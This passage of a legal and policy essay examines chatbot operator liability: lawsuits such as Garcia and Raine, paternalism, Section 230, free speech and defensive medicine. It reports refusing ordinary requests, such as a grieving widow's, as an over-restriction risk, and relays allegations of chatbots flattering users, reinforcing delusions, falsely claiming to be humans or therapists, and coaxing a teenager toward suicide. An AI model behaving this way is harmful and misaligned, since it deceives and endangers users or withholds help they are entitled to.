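Other conditions make under-compliance more likely. Many injured users won't sue, and those who do may struggle to prove that the chatbot caused the injury. A company close to bankruptcy has little reason to fear damages it could never pay. Public Knowledge says an occasional wrongful death suit is a "mere nuisance" for a company worth $500 billion, as OpenAI was at the time, but could ruin a small open-source team. So the critics' prediction seems most plausible for smaller companies with something to lose,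 in conversations where a death could lead to a lawsuit.

In the model, a vague duty can also lead operators to take too little care. This happens when court decisions are so unpredictable that extra care hardly changes the odds of being held liable. Over-compliance is most likely when operators know roughly what the law requires and falling slightly short is expensive.

A precise rule can also make operators restrict too much when they don't fully control the result. Calfee and Craswell point to earlier work on standards that depend on an outcome only partly within the defendant's control, and note that the incentives are the same. Under New York's list of banned outputs, for example, an operator can make banned replies rarer but can't rule them out, so it may over-restrict to lower the chance further.

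Companies have a reason to dislike uncertainty even when it doesn't change what they do. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain that greater uncertainty may change a company's compliance only slightly but make a penalty considerably more likely. This is why large corporations sometimes lobby for clear rules that are less favourable to them. The Chamber of Commerce coalition's request for a list of prohibited conduct fits this explanation, but it isn't evidence that its members would otherwise restrict too much.

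### Autonomy and paternalism

Many critics also think that restriction can wrong people, apart from any harm it does them. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic argument that a competent adult's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do something. Tom, who is 19, may be foolish to skip lectures to talk to a chatbot, but he could also skip them to play video games, and most people would object if the games company started monitoring his social life. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) includes user choice and autonomy among its principles for legislation, with privacy-respecting defaults that users can adapt.

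The argument against paternalism applies more directly to a law that leaves the operator little choice than to an operator restricting its own product, since the operator isn't using force and nobody has a general right to a particular chatbot. It is also somewhat odd to call a defensive refusal paternalistic, because a paternalist is trying to do the user some good, whereas an operator worried about lawsuits is protecting itself.

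Mill's argument does not extend to children, so for minors the critics mostly argue that parents should decide. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) objects that the bill does not allow for parental consent and treats a 13-year-old like a 16-year-old. EFF imagines a family that decides a companion would help an isolated teenager practise talking to people. These are good objections to a ban, but they are weaker against a default that parents can change, such as SB 1119's limits on memory and time.

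Parents' authority and teenagers' autonomy can also conflict. ITIF criticises a federal bill that would make platforms collect logs of children's conversations, on the grounds that some parents don't have their children's best interests in mind. A 16-year-old who is questioning her religion may need more protection from her parents reading those logs than from the chatbot.

### Whether refusing to help does harm

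A chatbot that encourages someone to injure himself clearly contributes to harm. It is less obvious that a chatbot harms a grieving widow by refusing to talk about her husband's death. On one view, it does if the refusal leaves her worse off than a reply would have. On another, it has only failed to benefit her, which is usually less serious than harming her. The common law is closer to the second view, since it generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers.

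The Hand formula avoids part of this dispute, because the widow's loss counts as a burden of the precaution whether or not anyone calls it harm. But someone who thinks doing harm is worse than failing to help would give her loss less weight.

For the invented reply from earlier, if a dollar of harm counted ten times as much as a dollar of lost benefit, the right threshold would move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The fully liable operator, which blocks at 1 in 100,000, would still be ten times too strict. Its threshold would be right only if harm counted about a hundred times as much as an equal loss from refusal. That weighting may be plausible when a life is at stake and refusal only deprives someone of a mildly amusing chat, but not when the person refused is also in serious need.

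Prior reliance also matters. An operator that encourages a teenager to confide in its chatbot every night for a year, then cuts her off without warning, has taken away something she had come to depend on, whereas an operator that never offered its chatbot to teenagers has failed to give them something. Chadha-Sridhar's account of duties to care, in which dependence activates the duty, supports treating these cases differently.

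### Dependence, manipulation and revenue

Supporters of broader duties reply that the appeal to choice works only if users choose freely. In a December 2025 letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, 42 attorneys general described sycophantic and delusional outputs as dark patterns that "subvert or impair people's autonomy". If they are right, leaving the chatbot unrestricted doesn't protect users' autonomy.

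The two sides appear to draw opposite conclusions from the same research. ITIF cites a study in *Science* which found that users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad, and concludes that removing sycophancy would take away much of what people come for. The California committee describes a *Science* paper, the Stanford study mentioned earlier, in which users of sycophantic AI came to trust it more and want to use it again. The committee takes this as a reason to intervene, because the feature that does the damage also increases use. The preference alone doesn't settle the matter, because people can enjoy flattery and still, on reflection, want a friend who tells them when they are wrong.

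An operator's influence on a user's choice doesn't always justify overriding it. Advertising influences people too, and a law that treated every attachment as manipulation would insult the many users who know what they are talking to. A better test is whether the user would still endorse the arrangement after understanding how it works. Tom might say in February that he wants to keep talking every night but would rather not get the evening messages that restart the conversation.

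For this reason, a rule against manipulative tactics is much less paternalistic than a refusal. Stopping the unprompted messages restricts the operator, while Tom can still open the app whenever he likes. ITIF itself objects to companions that act sad or distant when a child fails to log in, although it would rather let parents control this behavior than prohibit it.

The prediction that operators will restrict too much is also weaker for replies that earn more revenue. The threshold example assumed that every reply earns one cent. But if the companion keeps Tom talking for another two hours by telling him it would love him to stay in, that reply may earn five cents, and the operator will tolerate five times as much risk before blocking it. Operators would then have the most reason to allow the replies that deepen dependence.

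At a Brookings (2026) event on AI companions, the moderator said that a company designing more safely on its own would lose market share. Gaia Bernstein's Brookings policy brief, *From bans to recalls* (2026), argues that regulation can solve this by setting minimum standards for every competitor. The argument is convincing for features such as guilt-tripping, which companies use to win users from one another, but less convincing for Bernstein's own remedy of approval before release, which would keep a useful companion off the market until a regulator was satisfied. The public will blame a regulator for a death after approval but will rarely notice the people who went without help in the meantime, so regulators have much the same incentive to be cautious as operators do.

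## How courts treat foreseeability, causation and speech

Courts have not yet worked out what reasonable care means for a chatbot, which leaves operators with more to guess about. The best-known cases have mostly produced preliminary rulings. On a motion to dismiss, an American judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. A plaintiff who gets past this stage has proved nothing yet but can demand the company's internal documents, which gives the company a good reason to settle.

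### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised her allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

According to Garcia, Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mainly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of their replies were romantic or sexual. Within a few months he had withdrawn to his room, left his basketball team and written in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with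 the character and died by suicide. In those messages he wrote about coming home to the character, and it urged him to do so. Neither he nor the character mentioned death, so a filter that looks for explicit statements would probably have missed the exchange.

Under Florida law, nobody is liable for another person's suicide unless they owed that person a duty. A hospital owes one to patients in its custody because it can watch and restrain them. Garcia conceded that Character.AI never had custody of her son, but argued that its control over the chatbot was enough. Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for this. But Florida also recognises a duty when someone's activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". Conway held that releasing the app to the public met this test, given Garcia's many allegations that the defendants knew about the dangers.

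The duty therefore came from exposing the public to a risk, not from any relationship between chatbot and user. This is a more direct basis for a duty than those Fraser and colleagues or Wu propose, but the resulting duty is narrower. The operator has to reduce the risk or take precautions against it, but has no general duty to act in the user's best interests.

Conway also let Garcia pursue claims for defective design, failure to warn and deceptive practices. The deceptive practices claim was based on some characters' insistence that they were real people or licensed therapists. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She kept Google in the case because its employees had raised concerns about an earlier model, and she thought a jury could infer from this that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. The law professor Eric Goldman,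 in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that the companies may have dealt with those concerns before Sewell used the app. Conway couldn't consider evidence of that at this stage.

On free speech, Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that point in the case. She only declined to decide the question in the companies' favour on the arguments they had made. Tech Justice Law, which helped to bring the suit, therefore overstates the decision by summarising it as a ruling that the outputs are not protected speech.

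The judge never returned to the question. The case settled in January 2026, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*, before any appeals court had reviewed her ruling. The free speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's preliminary view of Florida law, which other judges may find persuasive but don't have to follow.

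### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 on claims including negligence and defective design. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking over several months, and that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened.

OpenAI answered the parents' allegations in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's arguments that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the platform. Like the parents' allegations, these are one party's claims.

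The misuse argument looks the weakest. Misuse generally helps a manufacturer only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and OpenAI's own figures imply more than a million suicide-related conversations a week. The 100 referrals are harder to assess. They may show that the safeguard worked and OpenAI did what a reasonable operator would do, or that its system detected the danger 100 times and continued the conversation. If a court accepted repeated referrals as reasonable care, operators could keep difficult conversations open with some confidence. Otherwise, they would have to consider ending those conversations or alerting someone.

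No ruling has settled this yet. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy (2026), in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, coordinated Raine's case with other suits against OpenAI so that one court can handle their shared questions. There were twelve suits in all, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more that it expected to be added. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family stresses that he had no history of mental health problems. If so, OpenAI could not use one of its main arguments against the Raines in his case.

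Other rulings from 2026 also leave reasonable care undefined. In April a federal judge let *Lyons v. OpenAI* proceed alongside a related state case. The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to Stein-Erik Soelberg killing his mother, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to his suicide, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge decided only that the state case might not resolve the federal one, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. In July a Delaware judge let a defamation suit over Google's chatbot proceed but put off its novel questions, according to Claims Journal (2026).

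The closest thing to a ruling on reasonable care came in a defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzlement. According to the ABA Journal, the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and confirmed within about an hour and a half that the claims were false. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently and so hadn't shown negligence. She also rejected the idea that releasing a system known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. That reasoning would help an operator accused of a single bad reply, but it would be much less useful against parents who can point to months of flagged messages and a competitor's better safeguards.

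### The attorneys general's suits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes their claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan attacks. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users and that no system can be perfect. No court has made findings on these claims.

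The states' suits against OpenAI rely on consumer protection law (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). A state usually doesn't have to prove that the company caused a particular death. It can try to show that OpenAI misled the public about how safe ChatGPT was, which makes the company's marketing as important as its chat logs. The same approach had already won $942 million from Meta. Meta had also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). An operator can reduce this risk by promising less, which doesn't harm users unless the operator also stops publishing useful safety results.

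Florida's suit, filed in June, could restrict users more directly. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the state's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors at all. If the judge agreed, the court would impose the ban that California's governor refused to risk by statute. Clay Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to guide legislators and other plaintiffs whether or not Florida wins.

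### Whether a suicide breaks the chain of causation

Judges traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. They made exceptions for people in custody and for people whose injury had left them unable to control the impulse. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court kept this rule for negligence but relaxed it for defendants who had meant to cause serious distress. Under that approach, a family suing for negligence has to show that the user could not control the impulse, which may be difficult if he was writing lucid messages shortly before his death. Families therefore have a reason to allege that an operator designed its chatbot to manipulate people.

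Courts have since moved towards asking whether suicide was the risk that made the conduct careless. A hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unwatched can't escape liability by arguing that the patient chose to die, because its duty to watch the patient was meant to prevent that choice. California's SB 243 strengthens this argument against companion operators, because a suicide that follows a breach of the required crisis protocol is the kind of harm the legislature meant the protocol to prevent.

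In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional, partly because liability might discourage people from offering such counselling. Operators could cite the case to argue that a chatbot resembles a pastor more than a psychiatric ward. The comparison works if the chatbot merely listened, but not if it made the user's condition worse, as the Raines allege. SB 243 also now requires operators to make the referral that the pastors didn't have to make.

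Even if suicide doesn't break the chain, the family must show that the user would probably have lived if the operator had taken proper care. Statistics alone may not be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 in 100,000 isolated teenagers seriously injure themselves in a year without a companion chatbot, and 40 in 100,000 do with one. If the chatbot simply adds cases, the chance that it caused any particular injury is

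(40 − 30) / 40 = 25%.

A civil court normally requires causation to be more than 50% likely, so statistics alone could prove it only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk. Yet in this example the chatbot would be responsible for a quarter of the injuries among its users. Families therefore rely on the conversations, which may show a particular user's thinking change in response to particular replies. Previous suicidal thoughts make causation harder to prove but don't rule it out, since negligence law also protects people who were already vulnerable.

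New York requires a physical injury for product liability, which would be a further obstacle for Tom, the student who stopped going to lectures. In December 2025 a federal judge there dismissed on that ground claims that the betting company DraftKings had designed its product to be addictive, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Tom has lost sleep and a term's education, so he might have no product liability claim in New York.

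### Whether a chatbot is a product

If a chatbot is legally a product, its maker can be liable for a defect even if the maker was careful. An operator that had documented reasonable measures would then have a weaker defence than in a negligence case. However, many courts judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its benefits, which is similar to the Hand formula used in negligence cases.

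Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, so Conway separated the app from what its characters say. Garcia could sue over defects in the app, such as missing age checks or the lack of a way to report problems, but not over "ideas or expressions within the app". Goldman thinks this distinction makes no sense, because nobody can describe an app's defects without describing what it communicates. He is right about some features, such as the characters' human mannerisms. Conway listed these among the design choices, but in a novel, a character's nervous stammer would count as expression. A missing age check is much easier to separate from what the characters say.

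In October 2023, by contrast, California judge Carolyn Kuhl held that social media platforms are not products but let negligence claims against them continue. A plaintiff who fails to show that a platform is a product may therefore still be able to sue for negligence.

Conway's distinction matters for over-restriction because operators can use it to judge which changes are most likely to protect them from liability. If liability follows design, verifying ages and stopping characters from claiming to be human protects an operator better than refusing to discuss death. But Sewell's last messages would have been dangerous in any app that failed to detect their meaning, so an operator can't rely on design changes alone.

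### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A chatbot operator seems to fit that definition, since its own system generates the replies.

Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 in Congress, told *The Washington Post* that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates content, as Reason reports. Character.AI had not raised that defense in *Garcia* by October 2025, which a commentator interviewed by Fortune (2025) took as a sign that companies doubt it would work.

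Operators can still argue in some cases that Section 230 protects them. A chatbot that repeats a passage from a website is passing on somebody else's words, and many Character.AI personas start from a description that another user wrote. Courts often ask whether the service contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In *Bouck v. Meta*, scam victims alleged that Meta's AI had generated text and images for fraudulent advertisements. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reports that in March the judge found a factual dispute over whether Meta's contribution was material, and said generating the advertisements would not be protected. The plaintiffs eventually lost for other reasons.

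A companion's replies have a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity than those advertisements did, because no advertiser supplied the message. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) likewise observes that courts have become more reluctant to apply the immunity at the dismissal stage. Operators should probably assume that Section 230 won't end a case about a companion's own words.

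### Whether closer monitoring increases liability

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 partly because two court rulings had left online services that moderated content more exposed to liability than those that ignored it. In 1991 a court found that CompuServe was not responsible for defamation on its service because it hadn't reviewed the material. In 1995 another court held that Prodigy could be responsible, largely because it moderated its message boards. If the statute doesn't cover generated text, chatbot operators could also increase their liability by moderating.

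In the Raines' case, the 377 flags on one teenager's account make it difficult to argue that nobody could have foreseen harm. Still, a flag proves only that software assigned a message a high score, not that a person read the message or that the user was in danger, and a system with many false positives will flag thousands of users who are fine. In a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument will be harder to make for an operator that scans every conversation for threats.

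Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten users a year suffer serious injuries and each has a 10% chance of winning a lawsuit. The operator can expect to lose one case a year. Monitoring prevents four of the injuries but leaves flags on the other six accounts, which raise those users' chances of winning to 30%. The operator is now worse off, because it can expect to lose 1.8 cases a year even though fewer users are injured.

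This changes if courts treat a failure to monitor as negligence. If each of the ten unmonitored users had a 25% chance of winning on that ground, the operator would expect to lose 2.5 cases without monitoring and 1.8 with it. Companion operators are closer to this situation, because New York requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and California's crisis protocol is hard to run without some detection. Not monitoring may not help an operator much anyway, because the conversations still exist, and a claimant can later run a detector over the logs and show a jury what the operator would have seen. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of the man she accused of stalking her.

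An operator is in the worst legal position when it flags conversations but doesn't respond to the flags. This encourages operators to respond, but a lawyer may prefer a response that looks decisive in court, such as ending the conversation, to one that helps more people, such as asking a careful follow-up question.

### Whether chatbot output is protected speech

The First Amendment limits government restrictions on speech, and since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) those limits have also applied to damages awarded in private lawsuits. Character.AI relied on this in *Garcia*. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), its motion argued that courts had dismissed similar suits over music, films, television and video games, and that the court should dismiss this one too.

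Conway thought the company had not explained how a chatbot resembles those media. She found Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about state laws on content moderation, more helpful. Barrett reasoned that when people write an algorithm to remove posts with a particular message, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. She then asked whether the same is true if a platform's owners "hand the reins" to an AI tool and let a language model decide what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation.

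Barrett's concurrence is weak support because she raised the question without answering it, did not need any other justice to agree with her, and was discussing the removal of other people's posts. Goldman says it is "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong" to doubt that words strung together are speech, and thinks the real question is who is speaking.

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that a company expresses itself by shaping its model's output, and that users have rights both to receive that output and to use it in their own speech. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Cass Sunstein agrees that the rights belong to people. He thinks AI itself has none, but that a law restricting AI can still violate the rights of its human users, especially if the law targets a viewpoint. Bambauer's *AI, Free Speech,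 and Duty* repeats Volokh's example that if AI output isn't speech, Florida could ban ChatGPT from criticising the state's governor.

That example is not very persuasive for cases where a companion returns a user's affection, because telling a 14-year-old "I love you too" expresses no view that a government might want to suppress.

 It shows that some chatbot output must be protected, and leaves open how far a state can go in regulating the rest.

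Operators also take a risk if they claim a chatbot's words as their own expression. Doing so makes it easier for others to sue them over those words, and gives up any argument under Section 230 that the words came from somebody else. Goldman notes that Character.AI avoided claiming to be the speaker and argued mainly from its users' right to receive speech.

Conway did accept that the company could assert its users' rights, just as the Supreme Court let a beer seller assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. This gives some legal weight to losses that negligence law tends to overlook. The widow who wants to talk about her husband can't sue over a conversation she never had, but an operator can challenge, on her behalf, a law that would prevent the conversation, though it will do so only when that suits its own interests. If the operator refuses her, she has no constitutional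 claim, because the First Amendment binds only the government.

Free-speech protection wouldn't make operators immune, since courts regularly award damages for fraud and defamation, which consist of words. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a case about a man who urged people he had met online to end their lives, Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting one, even when the assistance consisted of words. A ban on "encouraging" self-harm may therefore be open to a similar challenge, though a legislature may have more freedom when the listener is a child and the words come from a commercial product.

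### Scrutiny, vagueness and challenges to child safety laws

If chatbot output is speech, a court must decide how strictly to review a law that restricts it. The court applies strict scrutiny if the law depends on what the speech says, so the state must show a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it. A law that applies regardless of content faces intermediate scrutiny, which many more laws survive. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* explains that such a law must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, not burden much more speech than necessary, and leave adequate alternatives for communicating.

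The child safety laws differ in how vulnerable they are to First Amendment challenges. SB 1119's time limits apply whatever the child is talking about, so they would probably face intermediate scrutiny. New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions restrict speech based on its content and would probably face strict scrutiny. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and struck it down.

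The duty to assess and mitigate risks in California's SB 1119 could be challenged on free-speech grounds. In 2024 the federal appeal court that covers California upheld an injunction against a similar requirement in the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code. That law required online services to assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content, which the court thought would turn companies into censors for the state. California could reply that SB 1119 makes operators assess the behaviour of their own product, but the two duties are similar enough that a challenger could still cite the ruling.

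A law is also void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this test more strictly when a law carries criminal penalties or affects speech. In 2024 a federal judge blocked part of a Texas law, partly because he found its terms too vague. The blocked part required platforms to shield minors from content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" harms such as suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

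Courts have applied the duty of reasonable care for so long that they rarely consider it void for vagueness, even though it is vague in the everyday sense. A ban on "flattery or sycophancy" has no such history and applies directly to words. New York's list, which is meant to give operators more certainty than a general duty, may therefore be easier to challenge for vagueness. The attorney general could help protect the list by issuing regulations that define flattery.

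Recent challenges to social media laws have gone both ways. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. That ruling weakened Goldman's argument, made a few weeks earlier, that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks. In June 2026 a federal appeal court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick (2026), of the technology blog Techdirt, criticises the decision as a moral panic. A federal judge in California has held that platforms' recommendation algorithms are not protected expression, and the platforms appealed, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*.

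States have had less success defending warning labels. The trade group NetChoice sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a law that requires mental health warnings on social media (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). A court had already blocked a similar measure in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. New York's requirement to disclose that AI companions aren't human looks safer, because that is a plain fact, whereas the effect of social media on mental health is disputed.

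### What operators can infer from the rulings

An operator can reasonably expect that a well-pleaded case about a user's death will often survive a motion to dismiss, and that the operator's records will then be central to the case. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers and predicts that broad liability will lead developers to restrict their models' output.

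No court in these cases has found that a companion chatbot caused a suicide, that discussing suicide with a user is negligent, or that an operator must end such a conversation. A lawyer who cites *Garcia* as a reason to block all discussion of suicide is reading too much into it. The ruling gives more support to age checks, reporting tools and honest labelling, which would burden most users little.

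An appeal court's decision on whether output is speech might not help operators much, though it would attract the most attention. Courts could still uphold many duties if output is protected, and operators still wouldn't know what reasonable care requires if it isn't. A verdict for or against the Raines would also settle less than people expect, because juries don't explain their decisions and their verdicts don't bind other courts.

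The most useful ruling would be an appeal court's decision, after such a trial, on how the judge should have instructed the jury about reasonable care. The court could decide whether repeated referrals can amount to reasonable care, and what a flag proves about foreseeability. It could also decide whether jurors must consider what other users would have lost if the operator had cut off every conversation like Adam Raine's. If they must, an operator that had good reasons for keeping those conversations open could raise them in its defence.

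## What liability did to doctors, therapists and online platforms

Operators have to choose their safeguards long before an appeal court decides what reasonable care requires of them. Doctors, therapists and online platforms have faced the threat of lawsuits for much longer, and researchers have measured some of their responses.

### Defensive medicine

Defensive medicine is care that a doctor chooses mainly to avoid being sued. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) distinguishes a positive form, in which doctors order tests or treatment the patient doesn't need, from a negative form, in which they avoid risky procedures. In a survey of 889 specialists reported in *Defensive Medicine in Israel* (Asher, Greenberg-Dotan and colleagues, 2012), 60% said they practised defensive medicine and 40% regarded every patient as a potential lawsuit. But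 doctors who dislike malpractice law have a reason to exaggerate, so what they do when the law changes is better evidence.

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, looked for defensive treatment in the records of all elderly patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990. During those years, some states capped malpractice damages or otherwise directly reduced what doctors might have to pay. If doctors in those states cut back on treatment and their patients did no worse, the missing treatment had probably been defensive. Kessler and McClellan found that the reforms lowered spending by 5 to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications.

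According to Kessler's *The Medical Liability System*, hospital spending per heart attack patient rose by 23.8% between 1984 and 1990 in states without these reforms, but by 16.6% in states that introduced them between 1985 and 1987. The share of patients who died within a year fell by almost the same amount in both groups, 4.5 and 4.2 percentage points. After adjusting for other differences, Kessler and McClellan estimated that the extra care cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

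States that limit lawsuits might also differ in other ways that affect spending. To check, Kessler and McClellan looked at laws that shortened the time limit for suing, which should hardly matter for elderly heart patients because their injuries are apparent immediately. Those laws had no effect, which suggests that other differences between states did not produce the main result. Still, the study covers only elderly, seriously ill patients, and the reforms reduced liability without removing it.

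*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studies doctors who face no liability when they treat certain patients. Active-duty members of the US military can't sue over care at a military hospital. Their families can, and both groups can sue over care at a civilian hospital. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service member's treatment costs $9,000 on base and $10,000 off base, while a family member's costs $9,500 on base and $10,000 off base. Military hospitals are $500 cheaper even for patients who can sue, so only the other $500 of the service member's $1,000 difference, or 5% of the off-base cost, could come from immunity.

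According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), Frakes and Gruber used records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. They also studied the closure of some base hospitals, which moved service members from hospitals they could not sue to civilian hospitals they could. Both methods suggested that immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5%. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower, and patients' outcomes were not measurably worse. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely than others to be salaried, so they may gain less from extra tests, and service members are healthier than most patients.

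Immunity also left injured patients with little recourse. Service members can now file claims with the military, but the military approved only 20 of 597 malpractice claims between 2020 and 2024, according to *The Feres Doctrine*, a brief on the bar to lawsuits by the advocacy group Pacific Legal Foundation.

Childbirth gave a different result. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020) used the same military rules and found suggestive evidence that immunity increased caesarean sections, with no measurable harm to patients. Fear of lawsuits had apparently made these doctors intervene less. Doctors may avoid whichever choice they expect to be blamed for, and operators may do the same. A lawsuit over a harmful reply encourages operators to refuse, but the Raines also blame OpenAI for failing to act on hundreds of flags, and that claim encourages operators to intervene.

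### When liability changed little or improved care

Emergency doctors hardly changed how they practised after a legal change much larger than a cap on damages. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina made emergency patients prove gross negligence, which protected doctors from most malpractice suits. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared scans, hospital admissions and charges for Medicare patients in each of these states with those in neighbouring states from 1997 to 2011. The only reduction in the nine comparisons was a 3.6% fall in charges in Georgia.

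One reason may be that doctors don't know the law very well. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*, notes that their understanding of it tends to be incomplete and not to reflect real differences in their legal risk. Habit may also matter, since a doctor who has ordered a scan for every bad headache for 20 years may see no reason to stop.

Most studies do not detect a benefit from liability, although it could help where doctors are too careless rather than too careful. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link between deaths and the risk of being sued, and 5 found limited evidence of one. According to an editorial on the review, it combined subtle legal changes with very different measures of liability,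 such as insurance premiums, which may have hidden real effects.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, did find an effect. After five states capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005, preventable injuries in their hospitals generally became more common relative to comparison states. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found that quality seemed to improve when the law required a higher standard of care, but found no evidence that caps on damages made it worse. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe the gains as coming in areas where care had been poor. This is some of the most useful evidence for legislators, because it suggests that specifying what good care looks like can improve care more than increasing damages for poor care.

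Courtemanche and Garuccio collected more than 100 findings on malpractice reform and conclude that caps on pain-and-suffering damages generally reduce spending without harming patients. Their research had funding from a hospital association, which has an interest in that conclusion, but they report plenty of mixed evidence. Findings on diagnostic testing conflict, and one study found that caps increased scans. For caesareans and similar interventions, they count ten findings of a reduction, ten of an increase and thirty of no clear effect.

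The findings on the supply of doctors are more relevant to the worry that liability will make chatbots too restrictive. Several studies found that caps on damages increased the number of doctors in a state, although others found no change. One found an increase in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits but not in low-risk specialties. So liability probably leads some doctors to avoid the work most likely to get them sued, and studies of people who received treatment can easily overlook the patients who needed that work.

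### Therapists and the duty to protect

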